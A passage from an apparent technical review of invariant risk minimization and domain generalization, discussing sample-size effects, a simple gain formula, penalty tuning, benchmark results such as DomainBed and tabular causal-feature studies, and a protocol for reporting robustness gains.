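Zhou and colleagues give the difference between the two disagreement rates, but not the rates themselves or how colour behaves in the test environment. If a quarter of the labels had been wrong, as in the original coloured digits, a network that saw only shape could not have stayed above 75%, let alone reached the 93% in the last column. Shape must therefore determine the label almost completely, so this dataset probably resembles the covariate-shift version more than the anti-causal one. Pooled training needs colour only while it has too few examples to learn the shapes well.

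IRM's lead over pooled training shrinks as the sample grows because there is less left to gain. At 500 images, pooled training is 13 points below the network given only grey digits, and IRM recovers 3 of those points. At 2,000 images, the gap is 3 points and IRM recovers one. A method that trains on coloured digits while explicitly suppressing colour information recovers 5.5 points at 500 images and 1.5 at 2,000. Zhou and colleagues caution that the grey network has a different input, so it is only a rough guide to what an ideal invariance method could achieve.

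The trend is uncertain. Based on the spread over five runs, the 3-point lead is about two standard errors above zero, but the fall from 3 points to 1 is only slightly more than one standard error.

An average over the whole test set can hide a problem that affects only a minority of images, and for a hospital that minority may be the patients who matter most. Accuracy on the worst group of images gives a different impression. In one table, IRM's lead on coloured digits grows from 2 points at 1,000 images (62% against 60%) to 8 points at 5,000 (84% against 76%). In another, IRM is already 7 points ahead at 1,000 images (76% against 69%). The two tables presumably use different settings, so the growth from 2 to 8 points is hard to interpret.

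### A simple model of the gain

A simplified calculation with squared error helps to explain these patterns. Suppose pooled training would have an extra test error of B² with unlimited data, because it relies on spurious features, while the invariance method would have none. With N training samples in total, random variation in the estimates adds Vpool/N to the error of pooled training and Vinv/N to that of the invariance method. Subtracting one error from the other gives

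gain = B² − (Vinv − Vpool)/N

If the invariance method is the noisier of the two and B² is positive, the gain is negative in small samples and reaches zero at the break-even size

N* = (Vinv − Vpool)/B²

The next table uses made-up values to show how the gain can behave:

| B² | Vinv − Vpool | Gain at N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited data | Break-even size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
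| 1 | 200 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 200 | −1.9 | −0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 200 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | none |
| 1 | −200 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1 | none |
| 0 | −200 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | none |

The gain grows with sample size when the invariance method is noisier, and shrinks when it is less noisy. With enough data, the gain depends only on B². A small bias can make the break-even size very large, so an analyst who expects only a mild spurious correlation needs more data before an invariance method helps, and the eventual benefit is also smaller.

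The anti-causal and hybrid regressions resemble the fourth row, because IRM starts with a large advantage and keeps part of it. IRM is biased there too, so B² stands for the difference between the two methods' biases. The confounded regression and Zhou and colleagues' digit results resemble the last row. For the digits, multiplying IRM's lead by the number of images gives 1,500, 1,500 and 2,000, which is close to the constant the formula predicts when B² is zero, although three noisy points are too few to establish this relationship.

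An invariant predictor isn't necessarily noisier than a pooled one. In the drug example, once the analyst has left out the dose, random variation adds about 1/N to the error at the test hospital, compared with about 1.3/N for pooled training. But the analyst needs data to find out that the dose is spurious.

That is also why the formula fails for the anti-causal digits. If B² and the variance difference are chosen to match the gains at 10,000 and 60,000 images, the formula predicts a loss of about 255 percentage points at 1,000 images, but the actual result was a gain of 0.9 points. When IRM fails to detect the shortcut, it learns roughly the same predictor as pooled training. The gain therefore stays near zero until the sample is large enough for detection and then climbs, much as in the power calculation for the two similar hospitals. For a method like this, the sample size at which the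 gain starts to rise is more useful than a break-even size.

Lopez-Paz describes IRM as "doubly underspecified" because it has only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each. The formula accounts for the finite number of examples. Having too few environments also biases the invariance method, as in the anti-causal regression, and no value of N removes that bias.

### Why small samples favour spurious features

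The formula treats the errors of pooled training in small samples as random, but they can also be consistently biased towards the spurious feature. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) explains how this happens in a linear classifier with more weights than training examples.

Such a classifier can fit every training example, because it can use irrelevant inputs to memorise the examples that the useful features misclassify. Many sets of weights fit all the examples, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Memorising an example adds to that sum, so whether the classifier relies on shape or colour depends on how much weight each feature needs and how many examples it leaves to memorise.

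Suppose the colour agrees with the correct label for a share q of the N examples, and random mistakes then reverse a share η of the labels. A classifier that relies on shape has to memorise the η·N mistakes. One that relies on colour has to memorise (1 − q − η + 2qη)·N examples. The difference is

(1 − q)·(1 − 2η)·N

Let C be the average squared weight needed to memorise one example. Qiao and Low prove that if the shape feature needs more squared weight than the colour feature by at least C times this difference, the colour-based classifier has the smaller total with high probability. They assume that shape is harder to learn than colour, as it usually is for images.

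With 1,000 examples, a q of 0.99 and no label errors, a model that relies on colour must memorise ten more examples than one that relies on shape. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it must memorise 255 examples using colour and 250 using shape. The difference, which is the evidence against colour, has halved to five. With 10,000 examples and the same noise, the difference is 50, which makes the model much less likely to rely on colour.

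Qiao and Low's simulation was consistent with this account. It had five invariant inputs, five spurious ones and 3,000 irrelevant ones. With 1,000 examples and no label noise, pooled training classified even the minority group, whose spurious feature was misleading, almost perfectly. As they added label noise, the error on this group rose much faster than the error on the majority group. Training on more examples reduced both errors, even though the spurious correlation was as strong as before.

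More data from the same source helps here because the mistakes in the labels are independent of the spurious feature. Given the shape, colour doesn't help predict which labels are wrong. In the anti-causal digits, the colour copies the mistaken label, so it does predict the mistakes and remains useful however large the sample. In medical data, a larger sample should reduce pooled training's reliance on the treatment if clerks mistype diagnoses at random after treatment, but it won't if doctors prescribe according to a mistaken diagnosis and the dataset records that same diagnosis as the target.

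Larger models can make the small-sample problem worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) examined image classifiers trained with extra weight on minority groups. Increasing model size raised the error on the worst group, while models too small to fit all the training data did much better on that group but worse on average. Without the extra weight, the worst-group error was high for every model size. The paper studied reweighting, not IRM, but memorisation is a plausible reason in both cases. Once a network has memorised the minority examples, giving them more weight no longer forces it to learn a better rule.

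IRM can discourage memorisation. Qiao and Low compare its training steps with those of pooled training for a single example with label 1. If φ is the network's score for that label (in log-odds) and σ(φ) the corresponding probability, IRM multiplies the pooled step by

1 + 2λφ·[σ(φ) − 1 + φ·σ(φ)·(1 − σ(φ))]

When φ = 1, the network gives the label a probability of 73%. With λ = 10, the multiplier is about −0.45, so IRM lowers the score where pooled training would raise it. This makes it hard for the network to become confident about a label it can only memorise. The calculation shows only a tendency, because the actual penalty squares the average slope over each environment rather than the slope for a single example.

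On coloured digits, pooled training was competitive with IRM when there was little label noise, but fell well behind as the noise approached 25%. When Qiao and Low extended training from 5,000 to 20,000 steps at the highest noise level, pooled training memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not. Qiao and Low selected the models on data from the test distribution, which inflates every method's results. IRM's protection against label noise also has limits, since it did no better than pooled training on Ahuja and colleagues' 1,000 noisy digits.

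### How many samples it takes to recover the causes

When the variables are measured, simulations can show whether a method finds the causal parents. If it does, the analyst can obtain the full robustness gain, apart from a small error in estimating the coefficients. The probability of finding the parents at each sample size is therefore a good guide to how the gain changes as the sample grows.

In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) carry out the mixed-integer search that Fan and colleagues left for future work. Their estimator minimises the pooled prediction error plus a penalty for each selected input and a penalty for differences between environments in both the regression coefficients and the size of the remaining errors.

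The experiments used simulated systems with 20 variables and two, three, five or ten environments, with each setting repeated 100 times. For any fixed number of environments, the estimated coefficients became more accurate as the samples per environment increased, and the probability of selecting exactly the right parents approached one. With more environments, perfect recovery required considerably fewer samples from each.

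That comparison favours the settings with many environments, because the horizontal axis shows samples per environment. Ten environments of 500 samples contain five times as much data as two of the same size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater variety of interventions, which is plausible, but their curves don't separate variety from the total amount of data. Their error bound can't separate them either, since it does not improve with the number of environments. Someone with a fixed budget would need curves that hold the total number of samples constant.

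Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect of sample size in their 20-input simulations. Increasing n from 200 to 2,000 raised the share of invariant features found from 70% to 100%. Making the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise raised that share from 75% to 93%. Their fast search methods went from failure to success over a narrow range of sample sizes, while an exhaustive search was close to its best throughout. A flat stretch early in a learning curve may therefore be due to the search method rather than a lack of information in the data.

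Larger samples don't help identify the causal set when several sets of inputs are truly invariant. Zhang and colleagues show this with three environments and 13 candidate inputs. The true parents are X1 and X3, but X1 and X2 together are just as invariant. A cautious method should therefore report only X1, which belongs to every invariant set. The paper's tests, which build on the same idea as ICP, did this almost perfectly at fairly small sample sizes, and ICP did so once the samples were large enough. Methods that look for one complete invariant set kept reporting more false causes, even in an experiment with up to 10,000 samples per environment, because they couldn't tell which of the two sets was causal.

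Zhang and colleagues also used measurements from a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with a light source, two rotating polarisers and several sensors. Its causal structure is known, and five of the 11 inputs were parents of the target. Each environment contributed 1,000 observations. As the number of environments grew from three to ten, a faster approximate version of their estimator became the most accurate method overall by a measure that counts both missed and false causes. FAIR, the neural-network method of Gu and colleagues, found none of the parents, even after 10,000 training iterations. FAIR should have had an advantage because the polarisers' effects are nonlinear, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that its optimisation failed.

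### Photographs and pretrained networks

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst group at three sample sizes on Waterbirds, the dataset of photographs of birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The methods they tested included Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error, so the groups must be known in advance.

| Training images | Pooled | IRM | Group DRO |
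|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 68% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 74% | 79% | 82% |
| 10,000 or more | 79% | 83% | 85% |

IRM's lead over pooled training fell from 6 points to 4. The standard deviations are 2 to 4 points, so this drop could easily be chance, and a constant lead would fit the results nearly as well. Additional images helped far more than the choice of method. Pooled training with 5,000 images beat both alternatives with 1,000.

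Qiao and Low obtained a less favourable result for IRM with a ResNet-50 that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the number of training images fixed and varied the label noise. In one version of each dataset, each group formed its own environment. In the other, two environments contained all the groups in slightly different proportions. Worst-group accuracies were:

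| Dataset and environments | Pooled, no added noise | IRM, no added noise | Pooled, 10% noise | IRM, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, one group each | 86.7% | 87.0% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Waterbirds, mixed groups | 81.5% | 78.5% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| CelebA, one group each | 88.1% | 88.0% | 63.1% | 59.3% |
| CelebA, mixed groups | 71.7% | 75.4% | 65.4% | 62.4% |

IRM is ahead in only two of the eight comparisons, and its 3.7-point lead on CelebA is smaller than the uncertainty in its score. On four other datasets, where the environments were different places or image styles, pooled training had higher average accuracy than IRM at both noise levels tested, so the noise resistance that helped IRM on coloured digits did not appear there.

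Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, so it has less time to memorise wrong labels. It also starts with useful features, so the invariant ones may no longer be much harder to learn than the spurious ones. In CelebA, for instance, gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair. Both reasons imply that small samples harm pooled training less, which leaves less for an invariance method to correct.

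The mixed environments were also very similar, with the strength of the spurious correlation differing by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in the coloured digits. If the required sample grows with the inverse square of that difference, as in the model of Zhou and colleagues, IRM would need more than 25 times as many images to detect it. Ahuja and colleagues saw no clear gain on the anti-causal digits until they had between 5,000 and 10,000 images, so by this rough estimate the mixed photographs would require well over 100,000.

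## Choosing the penalty strength and testing the model in a new environment

The analyst has to choose the strength of the invariance penalty, λ, without seeing the environment where the model will operate. Analysts usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. If those data come from the training environments, this method tends to select little or no penalty.

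### Three ways to choose a setting

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three selection methods. The last column gives the compute needed to try 20 settings with five training environments.

| Selection method | Score for each setting | Assumption | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | Error on a held-out part of every training environment | The new environment resembles the training ones | 20 |
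| Leave one environment out | Average error on each training environment after training on the others | All environments come from one population | 100, plus a final one |
| Test-environment data | Error on labelled data from the new environment | Such data are available | 20 |

Holding out some of the training data leaves fewer samples to train on (a fifth are held out in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments) but keeps every environment. Leaving one environment out at a time lets the final run use all the data, but each model scored during selection has trained on one fewer environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results from test-environment selection to show what a better selection method might achieve, but they do not accept it as a valid way to compare methods.

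The drug example shows the problem with using held-out training data. The next table compares the earlier IRMv1 solutions' error at the two training hospitals (a = 1 and 2) with their errors at two possible new hospitals.

| λ | Held-out error at the training hospitals | Error at a = 2.5 | Error at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
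| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The held-out error ranks the four settings in exactly the wrong order for the hospital with a = −1. Larger validation sets would not help, because pooled training minimises the same average error that the validation set estimates. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same problem in neural networks. Versions of a network with high validation accuracy often did poorly in the test environment, which the paper attributes largely to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

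Leaving one hospital out cannot choose λ at all when there are only two. Each training run then has a single hospital, where ordinary least squares already satisfies IRM's scalar condition. Every λ therefore gives the same predictor and the same score, 0.59. With three training hospitals, the outcome depends on the third:

| Selection data | Pooled regression | Exposure alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
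| Held-out patients, a = 1, 2, −1 | 0.90 | 1 | Pooled |
| Leave one hospital out, a = 1, 2, 3 | 0.54 | 1 | Pooled |
| Leave one hospital out, a = 1, 2, −1 | 1.65 | 1 | Exposure |

Holding out one training hospital at a time selects the invariant predictor only if the correlation already reverses at one of those hospitals. Even then, almost all the evidence comes from a single round, in which the pooled model has an error of 3.12. Its errors in the other two rounds are 0.84 and 1.

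Labelled data from the test hospital are far more informative. About 24 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting that exposure alone predicts better than the pooled model. But a new regression fitted to those 24 patients alone would have an expected error of about 0.55, lower than either model's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise object to unrestricted use of test data because one could simply train on the data. They limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment, one per hyperparameter setting, and did not allow early stopping. With thousands of inputs, 24 patients would be too few to fit a new model, and their data might be best used to choose λ.

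### Choosing λ when no training environment reverses the correlation

If the data include the suspected spurious feature, the analyst can score the held-out examples in groups. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of 2,000 held-out pictures. Accuracy on the 200 mismatched pictures shows how much a model relies on the background, even though all the pictures come from the training environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing a model by average accuracy can do much worse than choosing it by accuracy on the worst group. It also points out that a method said to need no group labels should not be tuned with them.

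The smallest group in the validation set has to be large enough to be informative. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation sets in which most of the minority groups had only two examples. The validation scores were well above the final test scores, and for the more complex spurious features, the settings with the best validation scores were sometimes the wrong ones. If 20 models guessed at random between two labels, about five would get both examples right.

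Krueger and colleagues, who introduced V-REx, suggested tuning λ on a separate dataset with several environments of its own. This works only if the two datasets are related closely enough for the same λ to suit both. Otherwise, the analyst can fix λ in advance or report results for the whole range of values.

The right λ can also change with the number of environments. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* that adding environments can only lower the best achievable value of their invariance objective. They conclude that demanding invariance across many environments discards useful information. In their experiments with a fixed training budget, accuracy first rose and then fell as they added environments. But their objective has a penalty for every pair of environments, so going from three environments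 to six increases the number of penalties from 3 to 15, while the reward for predicting the label stays the same. Anyone who adds environments to such an objective should therefore retune λ before blaming the new environments for a drop in accuracy.

### DomainBed, WILDS and later comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran the best-known comparison of training methods. Their test suite, DomainBed, initially had seven image datasets and nine methods, including pooled training and IRM. For each dataset, they held out one environment at a time and trained each method on the rest with 20 random settings. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. Every method used the same network architecture and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts).

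No method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they selected the settings. The coloured digits were an exception to this pattern. The table separates them from the other six datasets and gives accuracy in the hidden environments:

| Selection method | Coloured digits, pooled | Coloured digits, IRM | Other six datasets, pooled | Other six datasets, IRM |
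|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test-environment data | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

The digit scores average over all three choices of hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the accuracies from other coloured-digit experiments.

The first and last rows show selections from the same 20 trained networks, so on the digits, the search for IRM settings had produced networks that did much better than pooled training, but selecting on held-out training data did not pick them. Leaving one environment out could not help much either, because with another of the three environments hidden, IRM had only one to train on.

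The choice of selection method does not explain the results on the other six datasets. IRM was behind on them under every selection method, and the gap was largest (1.8 points) when the settings were chosen using test data. DomainNet alone accounted for more than half of that gap.

The other standard collection is WILDS, the broad benchmark on which Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for IRM in 2021. Its shifts occur naturally; in one dataset, for example, the test images were taken several years after the training images.

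Later work has continued to improve the baseline on DomainBed. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teterwak and colleagues in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of pooled training, beat all the recent specialised methods. Nguyen and colleagues report in 2026 that their method, which requires invariance only within groups of environments, improves on strong baselines. Large pretrained models leave little room for improvement on some of these datasets. With CLIP, for example, pooled training is almost perfect on PACS, so PACS is no longer useful for telling good invariance methods from useless ones.

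### Do causal features predict better in new environments?

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), avoided tuning λ by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 classification tasks on tables of personal data, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, a benchmark for changes of environment in tabular data. For each task, they trained models in some environments and tested them in others.

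They sorted the features using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature. A broader group, called arguably causal, also included features that plausibly affect the target and features that both affect it and are affected by it. They also identified anti-causal features in five tasks.

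In the diabetes task, the environments were racial groups. The causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and current smoking were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change a person's weight and habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The causal group was often very small:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal (including causal) | Causal | Anti-causal |
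|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main results, using decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for new environments. They ran 50 tuning trials per feature group for each method and selected models on held-out data from the training environments.

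In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new environments, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features often did little more than predict the most common label.

Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the old environments to the new ones when the model used all the features than when it used only the causal ones. Accuracy fell less with the causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common outcome. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments, although in two of those tasks the anti-causal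 features did extremely badly on their own.

The automatic methods did not solve this problem. IRM, V-REx and three related methods never outperformed models using the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough environments to run these methods. ICP found possible causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

They trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets for each task. A few subsets beat the full set, but only in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

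Tuning could not bring back a feature that Nastl and Hardt had removed, so the selection problem cannot explain why the causal features did worse. Their result is strong evidence against dropping non-causal columns as a routine precaution, but weaker evidence about the theory, which requires the complete set of causal parents. Five causes of hospital mortality are unlikely to be the complete set, and other columns may act as proxies for the missing causes, as in Zuo and Wang's example. Nastl and Hardt agree that their findings do not contradict the theory and question only how often its assumptions hold.

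Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks with the largest reported gaps between causal and full models. Several features in the causal groups, such as race in the income task and age in the public health insurance task, had some of the largest changes in their relationship with the target, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. Either would explain the result, but an analyst who relies on expert judgement to find causes will face the same difficulties.

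They also simulated a target that depends on one causal feature and several other features, and reversed the effects of the other features in the test data. The model with only the causal feature then did better. The simulation shows that using only causal features can help when a relationship reverses, but not that any of the 16 tasks contains such a reversal. The other features also enter the equation for the target directly, so they behave more like causes whose effects change than like ordinary spurious features.

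### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlations

Pooled training may perform well because the benchmarks contain mostly covariate shift, which gives an invariance penalty nothing to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every DomainBed dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to the labels. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog have the same label. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise finds that these benchmarks do not deliberately create correlations between environments and labels. Some designers have treated a stable relationship between images and labels as a strength. *NICO++* (Zhang, 2023) presents its dataset as superior partly because this relationship changes less in it than in eight others.

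A second explanation is that the benchmarks contain spurious correlations that remain useful in the test environments. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. Under these conditions, models that are more accurate in the training environments should not tend to be more accurate in the test environment. Researchers call that tendency "accuracy on the line" because the models fall near a rising line when one accuracy is plotted against the other.

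The drug example shows both patterns. Models with lower held-out error have lower error in the new hospital when a = 2.5, but higher error when a = −1. On a benchmark made up of hospitals like the one with a = 2.5, models that use the drug dose would score better.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they examined, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case where relying on this pattern would be dangerous. A model meant to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an anti-causal feature, and it is absent in patients who still need a diagnosis.

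Discarding benchmarks risks circular reasoning, because if researchers discarded every one on which pooled training wins, invariance methods could never lose. The criterion of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues partly avoids this, because it depends on how the accuracies of many models relate and not on whether IRM wins. Accuracy on the line suggests that a benchmark is a poor test of reliance on spurious features, but its absence does not prove that the benchmark is a good one. The argument also does not show how often real deployments involve a harmful reversal. Nastl and Hardt put the burden on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where those methods work, and suggest two candidates: pneumonia deaths outside hospitals, and hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

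Average accuracy can also hide groups of examples on which models with better training accuracy have worse test accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations* (2025), searched standard test sets for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the test set. A search like this could find some groups by chance, but the examples in these groups had recognisable features in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance at the second hospital looked good.

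### Whether the methods work when the correlation reverses

Unsuitable benchmarks may not be the whole explanation, because the evidence is mixed on whether invariance methods do well when the correlation reverses. IRM gained 12 points on DomainBed's coloured digits with a good choice of λ, and it raised accuracy in all nine text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues. Results on clinical data were less encouraging. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to patient records and reversed them in the test. Methods designed for new environments clearly beat pooled training only when the correlation was so strong that pooled training did worse than chance. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

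Another possibility is that the benchmarks have too few training environments. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower limit on the number needed for a small error in a new environment, and blame this shortage for the disappointing results on DomainBed. Zheng and Teng object that a shortage explains why every method does badly, but not why pooled training sometimes does well with few environments. It also can't explain IRM's 12-point gain on the coloured digits, which took only two training environments. A shortage may still matter for photographs, which have many more possible spurious features.

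Different explanations probably apply to different datasets. On the coloured digits, selecting models on held-out training data was enough to erase IRM's advantage. On most of DomainBed, there was probably little for an invariance penalty to correct, and the penalty lowered accuracy somewhat. In the tabular tasks, the observed causes were incomplete and the other features mostly remained useful. The clinical results suggest that the methods themselves are also weak on realistic data. To measure that weakness properly, researchers would need to compare equally well-tuned methods at several sample sizes on a dataset with a naturally occurring reversal.

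### A protocol for reporting a robustness gain

1. **Choose the test environments before training.** Include at least one where the suspected correlation reverses or disappears, and one ordinary new environment to show what the invariant model costs there. If no real environment has a reversal, create one by resampling and describe it as artificial. Bell (2024) found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often disagree about the best method, and recommends relying on the one most similar to the problem at hand.

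2. **Give the baselines the same chances.** Pooled training should have as many tuning trials as the invariance method, the same pretrained network and data augmentation, and the same number of passes through the data. Include a pooled model with an ordinary penalty on large weights. For tabular data, add a model without the suspected features.

3. **State how you selected the settings.** Use the same selection method for every model. If it used test-environment data, say so and limit the number of looks. Keep the final test examples separate from those used for tuning.

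4. **Vary the sample size.** Train on at least four sizes, each two or three times the last, with the same environments in the same proportions. Tune λ again at each size. Report both the total number of samples and the number per environment.

5. **Repeat the whole procedure, including tuning.** Use the same data splits for both methods and report the average difference in error with its standard error. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, five runs give a standard error of 1.3 points. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 36 runs.

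6. **Report the error for each group as well as the average.** Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, tested a different kind of training objective on Waterbirds pictures with mismatched backgrounds. Overall accuracy was 47%, but it was 57% for land birds on water and only 11% for water birds on land.

7. **Shuffle the environment labels and train again.** The shuffled environments differ only by chance, so the penalty has no real differences to work with. Any gain that remains must come from something else, such as reduced memorisation.

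8. **Look for signs of failure.** A penalty near zero means little if the training error is also near zero. Predictions that barely vary suggest that λ is too large. If the best λ is at the edge of the range tested, widen the range. A gain that appears only when test data choose the settings shows that the method can find a better model, but not that an analyst without such data could pick it out.
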